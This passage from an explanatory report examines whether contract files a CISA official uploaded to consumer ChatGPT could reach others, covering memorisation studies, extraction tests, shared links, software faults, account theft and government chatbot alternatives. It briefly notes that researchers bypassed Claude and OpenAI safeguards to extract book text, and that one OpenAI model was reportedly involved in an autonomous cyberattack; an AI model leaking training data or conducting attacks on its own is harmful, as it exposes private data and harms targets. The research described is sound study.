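Ten bits can pick out one item from a list of about 1,000, which might be enough to record one rounded price but is far too little for the contract. However, models store more about some passages and almost nothing about others, so the average cannot rule out an exception. OpenAI also has not published the size of its models.

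Models use more of this capacity when facts are repeated more often in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Most private documents would appear far fewer than 100 times.

The most direct evidence on text that appears only once in training data comes from models built to test it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on ordinary web text plus book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. Each added item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups had to come from the training.

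They then checked whether standard tests could identify which texts the largest model was trained on. The tests score 0.5 if they are no better than guessing and 1 if they are always right.

| Copies in the training data | Test scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The tests could barely detect a passage that appeared only once in the training data. Getting a model to reproduce a passage is harder than detecting that the model was trained on it. Morris and colleagues trained some models for which a test identified training passages with a score of 0.97, yet the models could not reproduce any of those passages.

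Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They inserted a passage into training once and measured how much of it the model could recite afterwards. They concluded that models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters were extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one occurrence under normal training conditions. When they examined passages that models seemed to have memorised from a single copy, they found that they had missed other copies of some. For others, a version of the model saved before it trained on the passage could already write it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on how models change during training, adds that many such cases are reconstructions of text that follows a template.

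### Reasons for caution

These experiments do not rule out the risk. In the Hubble models trained on less data, accuracy on some test questions rose after just one copy appeared in the training data, so a model can learn something useful from a single exposure. A price is also much shorter than a book passage, which may make it easier to memorize.

The stage of training also matters. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, but had memorised more when the same texts were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Developers often use conversations in the later stages, where there is less text to dilute them. If OpenAI did this with Gottumukkala's chats, the risk may be higher than these studies suggest.

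OpenAI's models are probably much larger than the ones in these experiments, which would increase memorisation, but they are probably also trained on far more text, which would reduce it. Nobody outside the company can say which effect is stronger.

The best evidence against the reassuring view comes from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech generated 200,000 outputs from three models and searched each model's complete training data for matches. With no prompt, 6.6 percent of the outputs from one model, Comma, contained a run of at least 50 tokens that occurred only once in its training data.

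That figure is surprisingly high, but it probably overstates how well the model reproduces unique documents. A software licence with an unusual company name would count as occurring once, even if the training data contained thousands of nearly identical licences. Most of the long matches that Comma produced without a prompt were licences, code and templated pages. Barmina and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check how often their models' output would match 50 tokens of comparable text from outside the training data.

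The results for ordinary sentences are closer to how people use ChatGPT. When given one to continue, the models produced a long match in only 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs. The rate rose to between 1.4 and 2.8 percent for sentences on subjects close to the training data, so someone who asked about federal cybersecurity contracts would have a better chance of getting a match than someone who asked about cooking. All three were base models, which continue text and have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training could raise or lower the rates.

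### What commercial models repeat

Companies' finished products can still reproduce long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025, counting only close matches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. From OpenAI's GPT-4.1 they recovered 4.0 percent, all of it from the first chapter, before the model refused to continue. They had to bypass the safeguards of the Claude and OpenAI models to get these results.

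Famous novels are close to a worst case because copies and quotations of them are all over the web. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had already memorised heavily, but most of their attempts still recovered no more than 10 percent. They recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel. As expected, no model could continue a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. A contract that existed in a few government mailboxes would be much more like *The Duchess War* than like Harry Potter.

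A model can also memorise a passage without being likely to reproduce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 percent of the book was text that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. For the rest of the memorised text, the evidence was that the model gave it a tiny probability, but one much higher than it gave comparable text it had not trained on.

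This helps to answer the worry about ChatGPT's 700 million users. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a passage, then the chance that it appears at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 10⁻²¹, about the lowest value that Cooper and colleagues accepted as evidence of memorisation for every book they tested. If 700 million people each made ten requests a day for a year, they would make about 2.6 trillion requests. Even if every request were a perfect prompt for this passage, the chance that it would appear would be about 1 in 400 million. If *p* were one in a million, it would appear almost immediately. The number of users therefore matters only if the model has memorised the passage fairly strongly, and few users would ever ask about a CISA contract.

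### One contract file

Suppose one of the files was a contract with Quillmere Systems, the invented supplier from the masking example. The contract states when the government may end it, a total price of $12.6 million and an hourly rate of $187.43 for a senior analyst. Its contract number is at the top of every page. Suppose also that OpenAI trained a model on the file once, and that the model later produced one of these details for a stranger.

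| Detail | Where else the model could have learned it | What its appearance would show |
|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Federal regulations and thousands of public contracts | Nothing |
| Contract number | Government spending records, after the award | Little, unless the number was still unpublished |
| Total price | The same records, or a lucky guess | Little, for the same reason |
| Hourly rate | Probably nowhere public | Some evidence of memorisation |

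A model could reproduce the termination clause perfectly without having trained on this contract, because federal contracts repeat much of the same language. If a reporter asked ChatGPT for "CISA contract language" and received two pages of accurate legal text, that would not show that the model had trained on the uploaded files.

The hourly rate is much better evidence, though one correct figure could still be luck. If all 20,000 possible rates from $100.00 to $299.99 were equally likely, a random guess would be right once in 20,000 times, and three guesses in a row would all be right about once in 8 trillion. Real rates are more predictable, because companies favour certain figures and pay senior staff more than junior staff, but three exact matches would still be hard to explain as lucky guesses.

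If the model trained on the contract, it may also have seen the same details more than once. A number printed at the top of 40 pages appears 40 times in a single file, and GPT-2 memorised strings that were repeated within one document. ChatGPT's summary might have repeated the price, and Gottumukkala might have uploaded both a draft and a final version. The copies would not have to be identical, because Wei and colleagues found that a model could learn personal details from differently worded versions of the same biography. OpenAI might also have used the same training text more than once.

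Even a genuine leak might not help a rival bidder much. ChatGPT sometimes generates plausible but false figures, so a competitor who received "$187.43" could not tell whether it was Quillmere's real rate. Someone who already had part of the contract could judge better, but would have less to learn.

### A fair test

Asking ChatGPT about the contract would show almost nothing about whether other users could see it. ChatGPT might invent an answer or find a public award notice on the web. If the question contained part of the contract, ChatGPT might copy that part. Cooper and colleagues found that a model repeated passages supplied in the prompt equally well whether or not it had trained on them. Anyone who pasted the real contract into consumer ChatGPT as a test would also be repeating the original upload.

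A better test would compare a model that could have trained on the files with one that could not. GPT-4.1 is a suitable earlier model, because its training data ended in June 2024 and OpenAI released it in April 2025, before Gottumukkala joined CISA. The later model should be one that OpenAI trained after August 2025, using chats from that summer. OpenAI would have to help, because outsiders usually cannot see the exact probabilities that its models assign to text. The test could work like this:

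1. DHS chooses details from the files that nobody has published, such as hourly rates, before anyone sees a result.
2. For each one, it collects 999 real rates from similar contracts that nobody is known to have uploaded. These are the decoys.
3. OpenAI puts the real rate and each decoy into the same sentence, with web search switched off, and records how probable the model finds each version.
4. OpenAI repeats this with the other model.

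Cooper and colleagues give a formula for turning such a ranking into a measure of surprise:

p-value = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real detail) ÷ (number of decoys + 1)

If no decoy scores as high as the real rate, the p-value is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. A rate the model had never encountered would outscore every decoy only about once in 1,000 tests. If 411 decoys score at least as high, the p-value is 0.412, which is unremarkable.

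The decoys must resemble the real rate in every way that matters. If companies prefer rates ending in .00 or .50 and the decoys are random numbers, a real rate could rank first just because it looks more natural. The earlier model can be used to check for this, since it would also rank the natural-looking rate higher.

| Earlier model | Later model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate ranks near the top | Real rate ranks near the top | The rate was easy to predict or already public |
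| Real rate has an ordinary rank | Real rate ranks near the top | The later model learned it from the upload or another copy |
| Real rate has an ordinary rank | Real rate has an ordinary rank | No sign of memorisation, but OpenAI may still have trained on the file |

Longer passages would make the result more reliable. Cooper and colleagues tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones that it could not have trained on. It correctly completed the next 10 tokens for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones, so prediction alone can explain roughly a quarter of its apparent successes. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the newer ones.

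Testing many details would create false alarms. If DHS checked 200 details and counted any p-value of 0.01 or less as evidence of training, it should expect about two false alarms even if the model had trained on none of them. DHS would need a stricter threshold, or a second test on fresh details from the same file.

A positive result would still leave the source uncertain. Quillmere's own staff might have put the proposal into ChatGPT while writing it, and their account settings might have allowed OpenAI to train on it. DHS would need to ask the company before blaming Gottumukkala's upload.

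The Hubble tests could hardly detect texts that had appeared only once in the training data, even though the researchers knew exactly which texts those were. Failing to find the contract in a model would therefore be reassuring about what other users could see, but it would be very weak evidence that OpenAI had not trained on it.

### Shared links

Other users could also have seen the files even if OpenAI had not trained a model on them. ChatGPT lets users create a public web page showing one of their chats, and anyone with the link can open it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI also offered a checkbox that let search engines find these pages.

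At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google searches were turning up nearly 4,500 such chats, some of them very personal. Many users had apparently not understood what the checkbox did. OpenAI removed it almost at once, said it had been a short experiment, and began working with search engines to remove the pages from their results. By then other people had made copies. 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

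If Gottumukkala uploaded the files in mid-July, the checkbox may have been available, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the first week of August. Search engines found only chats that users had chosen to share, so he would have had to create a link and then tick the box. There is no report that he did either. The DHS reviewers could have checked this in a few minutes, because ChatGPT's settings list a user's shared links.

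A shared page might not have included the PDF itself, but it would have shown ChatGPT's answers about it.

### Software faults

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. The company traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. When a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next request on the same connection could receive data intended for someone else. OpenAI said some users might also have seen the first message of another person's new chat. The fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

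This fault is the clearest example of ChatGPT showing one customer's material to another, and it did not involve anything a model had learned. A title alone can be sensitive, because ChatGPT writes it from the start of the conversation. A supplier could learn something useful from a title such as "Comparing bids for network monitoring". But OpenAI fixed the fault more than two years before Gottumukkala's uploads, so it cannot have exposed them.

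In November 2025, Ars Technica reported a different fault, in which some people's ChatGPT prompts had appeared in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches lead people to their pages. ChatGPT had apparently sent whole prompts to Google when searching the web. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem affecting a small number of searches.

Website owners began noticing the strange entries around September, after the last date anyone has given for Gottumukkala's use of ChatGPT. If the fault began earlier, it could have exposed a question he typed but probably not an attached contract. Nobody has reported finding a prompt about CISA contracts among the entries.

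### Stolen accounts

Anyone who logged in to Gottumukkala's account, for example with a stolen password, could have read every chat still in it and opened the files. Thieves often use malware to copy saved passwords from victims' browsers, then sell them in bulk. In June 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding ChatGPT login details from more than 100,000 infected devices. In February 2025 a seller claimed to have the details of 20 million OpenAI accounts. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of a break-in to its systems, and other researchers thought the seller's sample came from infected devices.

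The head of CISA would be an attractive target, and a personal account lacks some protections an employer can impose, such as allowing logins only from government computers. There is no public information on whether Gottumukkala used a strong password or two-factor authentication, and no report that anyone stole his password or got into the account. OpenAI's login records could help show whether anyone did, if they still cover that period.

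The risk from a stolen password would last only as long as the chats stayed in his account. If he deleted them in August 2025, a thief who logged in that September would not have found them, although OpenAI's legal archive might still have held a copy.

### Breaches at OpenAI and its suppliers

An intruder in OpenAI's own systems could reach far more than one account. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the break-in happened too early to involve the CISA files.

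In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, which it had used to analyse activity on its website for developers. The intruder had copied names, email addresses and approximate locations, mainly of people with API accounts. OpenAI said the data did not include chats, passwords or payment details. If Gottumukkala also had an API account, the breach might have revealed his email address, but not what he uploaded.

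Neither company has connected these incidents to CISA. The lack of public evidence is less reassuring here than it is for shared links, which reporters and researchers could find with an ordinary search. A criminal might advertise stolen contract files, but a foreign intelligence service would have every reason to hide that it had them.

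## What enterprise, government and in-house chatbots would have changed

In the summer of 2025, DHS already had a chatbot, DHSChat, that staff could use for FOUO documents. It would probably have kept the contract files in a system the department controlled. With ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI would still have received the files, but it would not have trained on them by default, and the agency would have decided when to delete them. Some contract papers might have been off limits in either tool, because the rules also restrict who may see them.

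### Five products compared

The table shows how things stood in July and August 2025. Some customers of OpenAI's API have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores neither the text their software sends nor the answers.

| | Consumer ChatGPT | ChatGPT Enterprise | ChatGPT Gov | API with zero data retention | DHSChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls retention** | The user | The agency's administrators | The agency | OpenAI keeps nothing; the agency controls its own copies | DHS |
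| **Training by default** | On | Off | Off | Off | No sign of any |
| **Location of the data** | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's systems | The agency's account on Microsoft's cloud | The agency's software, after passing through OpenAI's | A secure DHS environment |
| **Who can audit use** | The user and OpenAI | The agency and OpenAI | The agency | The agency, if its software keeps logs | Presumably DHS |
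| **Preservation order** | Applied | Did not apply | Probably did not apply | Did not apply | Probably did not apply |
| **Open to CISA staff** | Only by exception | No known DHS subscription | No known DHS installation | No known CISA application | Probably, for at least some |

Lightcap set out the rules for OpenAI's own services in June 2025 but did not mention ChatGPT Gov. The order probably did not apply to it or to DHSChat, since OpenAI does not appear to have stored chats from either.

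The order also covered chats on some business subscriptions, including ChatGPT Team, a version for smaller organisations where each user decided which conversations to keep. A Team account would have kept the files out of training but would not have prevented their retention.

With ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI supplies the software and the agency installs it in its own account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. "We're basically giving them the software itself," said Felipe Millon, who led OpenAI's government sales, in GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency With ChatGPT Gov*. The model also runs on Azure, so an uploaded contract would go to Microsoft's computers, under whatever terms the agency had agreed with Microsoft.

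Ordinary ChatGPT accounts don't offer zero data retention. To get it, CISA would have needed an agreement with OpenAI and a program of its own to send the contract's text through OpenAI's API and display the answer. OpenAI's servers would still have processed the text, but any lasting copy would have been in CISA's program. Without that agreement, OpenAI normally kept API logs for 30 days, and the preservation order covered those logs.

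DHSChat runs on what Boyce called "the same AI technology" as commercial chatbots. When it opened in December 2024, it was available to about 19,000 headquarters employees and selected pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies. Murray reported that everyone in the Coast Guard got access in June 2025. Neither account mentions CISA, but it is an operating agency, so some of its staff probably had access by then. An acting director who could get an exception to a department-wide ban could surely have got a DHSChat account.

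### What an agency can see and delete

The Treasury Department's version of ChatGPT Enterprise shows how much an agency can control. According to the *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026), the system deletes uploaded files after 48 hours and chats after 30 days. Staff must take a course on acceptable use, agree to rules of behaviour and log in with more than a password.

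If CISA had used the same settings in 2025 and an official had uploaded a contract on July 15, the file would have disappeared from the workspace on July 17, and the chat would have disappeared on August 14. With OpenAI's usual 30 days for erasure, the chat should have been fully erased by September 13. A consumer chat had no scheduled deletion date unless the user deleted it.

Treasury's security operations centre also receives users' prompts, conversations and the names of their uploaded files through OpenAI's Compliance API. With a feed like this, DHS reviewers could have learned, without Gottumukkala's cooperation, how many files he uploaded, what they were called and what he asked ChatGPT to do with them. Treasury's assessment mentions only the names of files, though, so the reviewers would have had to find the originals on government computers to see what was in them.

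This would have helped DHS investigate an improper upload but would not necessarily have stopped one. Treasury's assessment lists the risk that a user "may upload documents or submit prompts that contain unauthorized or restricted information".

Government paperwork is not always a reliable guide to what a vendor does with data. HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2025), completed on August 29, says the department's ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization". HHS staff logged in through the department's own system, so this was probably a business version, and OpenAI says it does not train on data from business versions by default. HHS may have meant that ChatGPT would adapt its answers to each user, or it may have copied a description of the consumer product. An official would have needed to read the agreement with OpenAI to learn whether a contract could end up in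 a training set.

### What FedRAMP checks

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. A company provides evidence of how it runs a service, including how it controls access, protects data and handles security incidents. Approval comes at a Low, Moderate or High level, depending on how much damage a breach could do. Agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of each examining the service from scratch.

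The process became faster in 2025 with a new version, FedRAMP 20x. OpenAI (2026) says it relies on security indicators, automated checks and continuing reports on how the company operates the service.

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to keep each customer's data separate and offer features such as single sign-on, which lets an agency manage logins centrally, and access rights based on a person's role. If the company trained a model on an agency's data, what the model learned could not leave the agency's environment without permission, though this condition did not ban the training itself.

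FedRAMP does not decide which documents an agency's staff may upload. OpenAI said in its announcement that use is "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions", and FedRAMP lists only one such authorisation for the service. A reviewer checking OpenAI's encryption also cannot know whether a particular contract contains a bidder's prices or who needs to see them.

Approval does not set a deletion date either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, current in late 2026, says that conversations follow the agency's own retention policy and that FedRAMP does not require deletion after 30 days. An agency could keep them for years.

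The FedRAMP approval covers a specific service, not everything the company sells. HHS employees reached their department's ChatGPT through the same public website that consumers use, and their login set their accounts apart. An official who logged in to that site with a personal account would get none of the protections that FedRAMP had reviewed.

### When the alternatives became available

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) announced the company's first government offer, ChatGPT Gov, on January 28, 2025, about six months before the uploads. The company said that hosting the software themselves would help agencies approve it faster for "non-public sensitive data". Each agency still had to install and authorise it. Millon thought customers could have it running within a month. By that estimate, DHS could have set it up before the summer.

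ChatGPT Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorisation then, which was an obstacle to federal use but not an absolute bar. OpenAI said the Air Force Research Laboratory was already using it for administrative work and coding, and Los Alamos National Laboratory was using it for research.

The main offer came just too late. On August 5, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, said it had approved ChatGPT for its purchasing schedule, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies can buy ChatGPT for $1 through GSA deal*. The next day, GSA (2025) announced that any executive branch agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. OpenAI promised in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) not to train on federal users' inputs or outputs.

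The offer came about three weeks after Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT, if CISA is right that he stopped in mid-July. But if the August alerts recorded new uploads, he may have been using a personal account the same week his agency could have bought a business one for a dollar. CISA would still have had to sign up, configure the service and approve it for its own data.

FedRAMP approval took longer. On August 18, 2025, OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November. A Low authorisation would not have been enough for contract papers that qualified as CUI, because the 2016 CUI regulation requires at least moderate confidentiality protection. FedRAMP's listing now shows the service at Moderate and dates its certified status to January 9, 2026, but OpenAI did not announce Moderate until April 27. The January date may refer to an earlier approval at the lower level.

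The authorised government service offered GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On August 4, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the service had added the GPT-5.6 models. Kelley also noted that one of the advanced models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack a few weeks earlier. FedRAMP approval mainly covers how securely a company runs its service, so it gives little assurance about what a model might do when acting on its own.

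The government version still lacks some consumer features, but one of its restrictions would have been useful here. Web search in its browser version uses pages OpenAI has already stored instead of searching the live web for each request. That should prevent a repeat of the fault that apparently sent some users' prompts to Google.

### The October 2026 contract clause

OpenAI wrote the promises that came with the $1 offer. GSA has since written its own terms, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add them to existing contracts.

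Under the clause, companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The duties also apply to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause is much stricter than the consumer terms, but it still lets people outside the government see a file when their work requires it.

The clause also protects "government usage context", which is information that exists because the government used an AI system and that reveals how the government works or allows someone to infer something important about its non-public activities. For example, a log might show that CISA's acting director asked for a comparison of three network-monitoring products on July 15. Even if the log contained no contract text, a supplier could guess that CISA was about to buy one. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law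 specialist at George Washington University who had proposed a similar test, welcomed the definition (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

GSA's first draft of the clause, from March, banned contractors from using government inputs or outputs to train or improve their AI systems, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). GSA revised the clause in June and again before issuing it. Will's account of the final changes does not mention GSA dropping the ban, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the result "a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data". The ban probably survived in some form, but the exact wording matters because "improve" could cover much more than training.

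Some companies remain unhappy with the clause. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

OpenAI's newer federal deal offers agencies half-price access for 27 months, and GSA expected it to take effect on October 1, 2026. GSA says its AI terms are part of the deal, but it announced the deal in September, before the final clause came out. Even if these terms had existed in 2025, they would not have helped, because the clause applies when the government buys AI, and a personal account is not a government purchase.

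### Whether another product would have prevented the problem

Consider the evaluator's scoring sheet from the invented network-monitoring purchase. An official uploads it in July, two months before CISA awards the contract.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI would not train on the sheet by default, and the agency could have it deleted within days, though OpenAI would hold it until then. The agency's contract would also restrict what OpenAI could do with the sheet, an improvement on a personal account. But a general subscription would not prove that the contracting officer had authorised OpenAI to receive source selection information.

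Agencies disagree about how far a business account solves this. Uploading the scoring sheet would violate the HHS rules on procurement-sensitive information whatever the terms of the account, but Treasury lets its staff use ChatGPT Enterprise on "all but the highest sensitivity data sets". The two departments published these positions about five months apart, and both were probably about the same product.

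ChatGPT Gov would keep the sheet in the agency's own Azure cloud account. Microsoft would be the outside company holding it, but agencies already store a lot of sensitive email and files with cloud providers under contracts written for that purpose. An agency that had approved its Azure account for source selection documents would have little reason to treat the chatbot differently.

DHSChat would have avoided most of these difficulties. Murray told Coast Guard members that they could use it for FOUO material, so DHS had evidently accepted such documents on the system. But DHSChat let a user save chats and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. If the official shared the scoring sheet with ten people and only three were evaluating the bids, the other seven would have had access without a need to know, and the official might have broken procurement law even though the file never left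 the department.

Another limit was that the Coast Guard notice allowed CUI only if it had "no special designations", which may have excluded categories with extra legal restrictions. If so, the scoring sheet could have been off limits in DHSChat too. A blank template or a routine invoice marked FOUO would have been allowed.

DHSChat would have removed the main objection to uploading ordinary FOUO paperwork. ChatGPT Enterprise would have reduced the possible harm, but whether the uploads were allowed would have depended on what CISA had approved it for. The choice of product would have mattered least for the most sensitive documents, because someone with authority over the purchase still had to decide who could see them.

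### Whether blocking ChatGPT made things worse

The DHS ban arguably contributed to the problem. When an employer blocks a useful tool, some people will ask for exceptions and others will use personal accounts on their own phones. An exception may give one person access without the controls that come with an agency subscription. A private phone is worse, because the department's sensors cannot detect what is entered on it.

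DHS employees wanted commercial chatbots. By December 2024, according to Boyce, thousands of them had taken the training and were using the tools. DHS withdrew its approval about five months later. OpenAI said in January 2025 that more than 90,000 people at over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had used ChatGPT since 2024. That averages about 26 people per agency, which suggests that many users were individuals or small groups rather than whole workforces. But OpenAI did not say how many used personal accounts, and all its examples were of agencies using business versions or taking part in an official pilot.

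This is evidence of demand, but it does not show what people did after a ban. DHS has not published how many exceptions it granted or how many staff turned to personal accounts. Gottumukkala's exception is the best-known example, but a senior official may not be typical of other staff.

His case also does not fully fit the argument, because DHS offered its staff a chatbot, DHSChat, and was opening it to more people that same summer. Lifting the ban would not have allowed the uploads either, since the old rules limited ChatGPT to public information. Perhaps DHSChat was slow or gave poor answers, or he wanted to judge whether CISA should buy the commercial product. Either could be a good reason to try ChatGPT, but he could have tested it on a published request for bids.

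The argument is more convincing as a criticism of the kind of exception he received. Other federal bodies were already using ChatGPT Enterprise, so DHS could have required a business account with training off, a short retention period and a record of every upload. He could then have tested much the same technology, and his reviewers would have had far less to reconstruct.

Exceptions are likely to remain important at DHS. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the prohibitions on particular uses, and that experts were alarmed. Such a waiver could give an official access to a blocked chatbot, but it could not override the procurement statutes that protect bidders' prices before an award.
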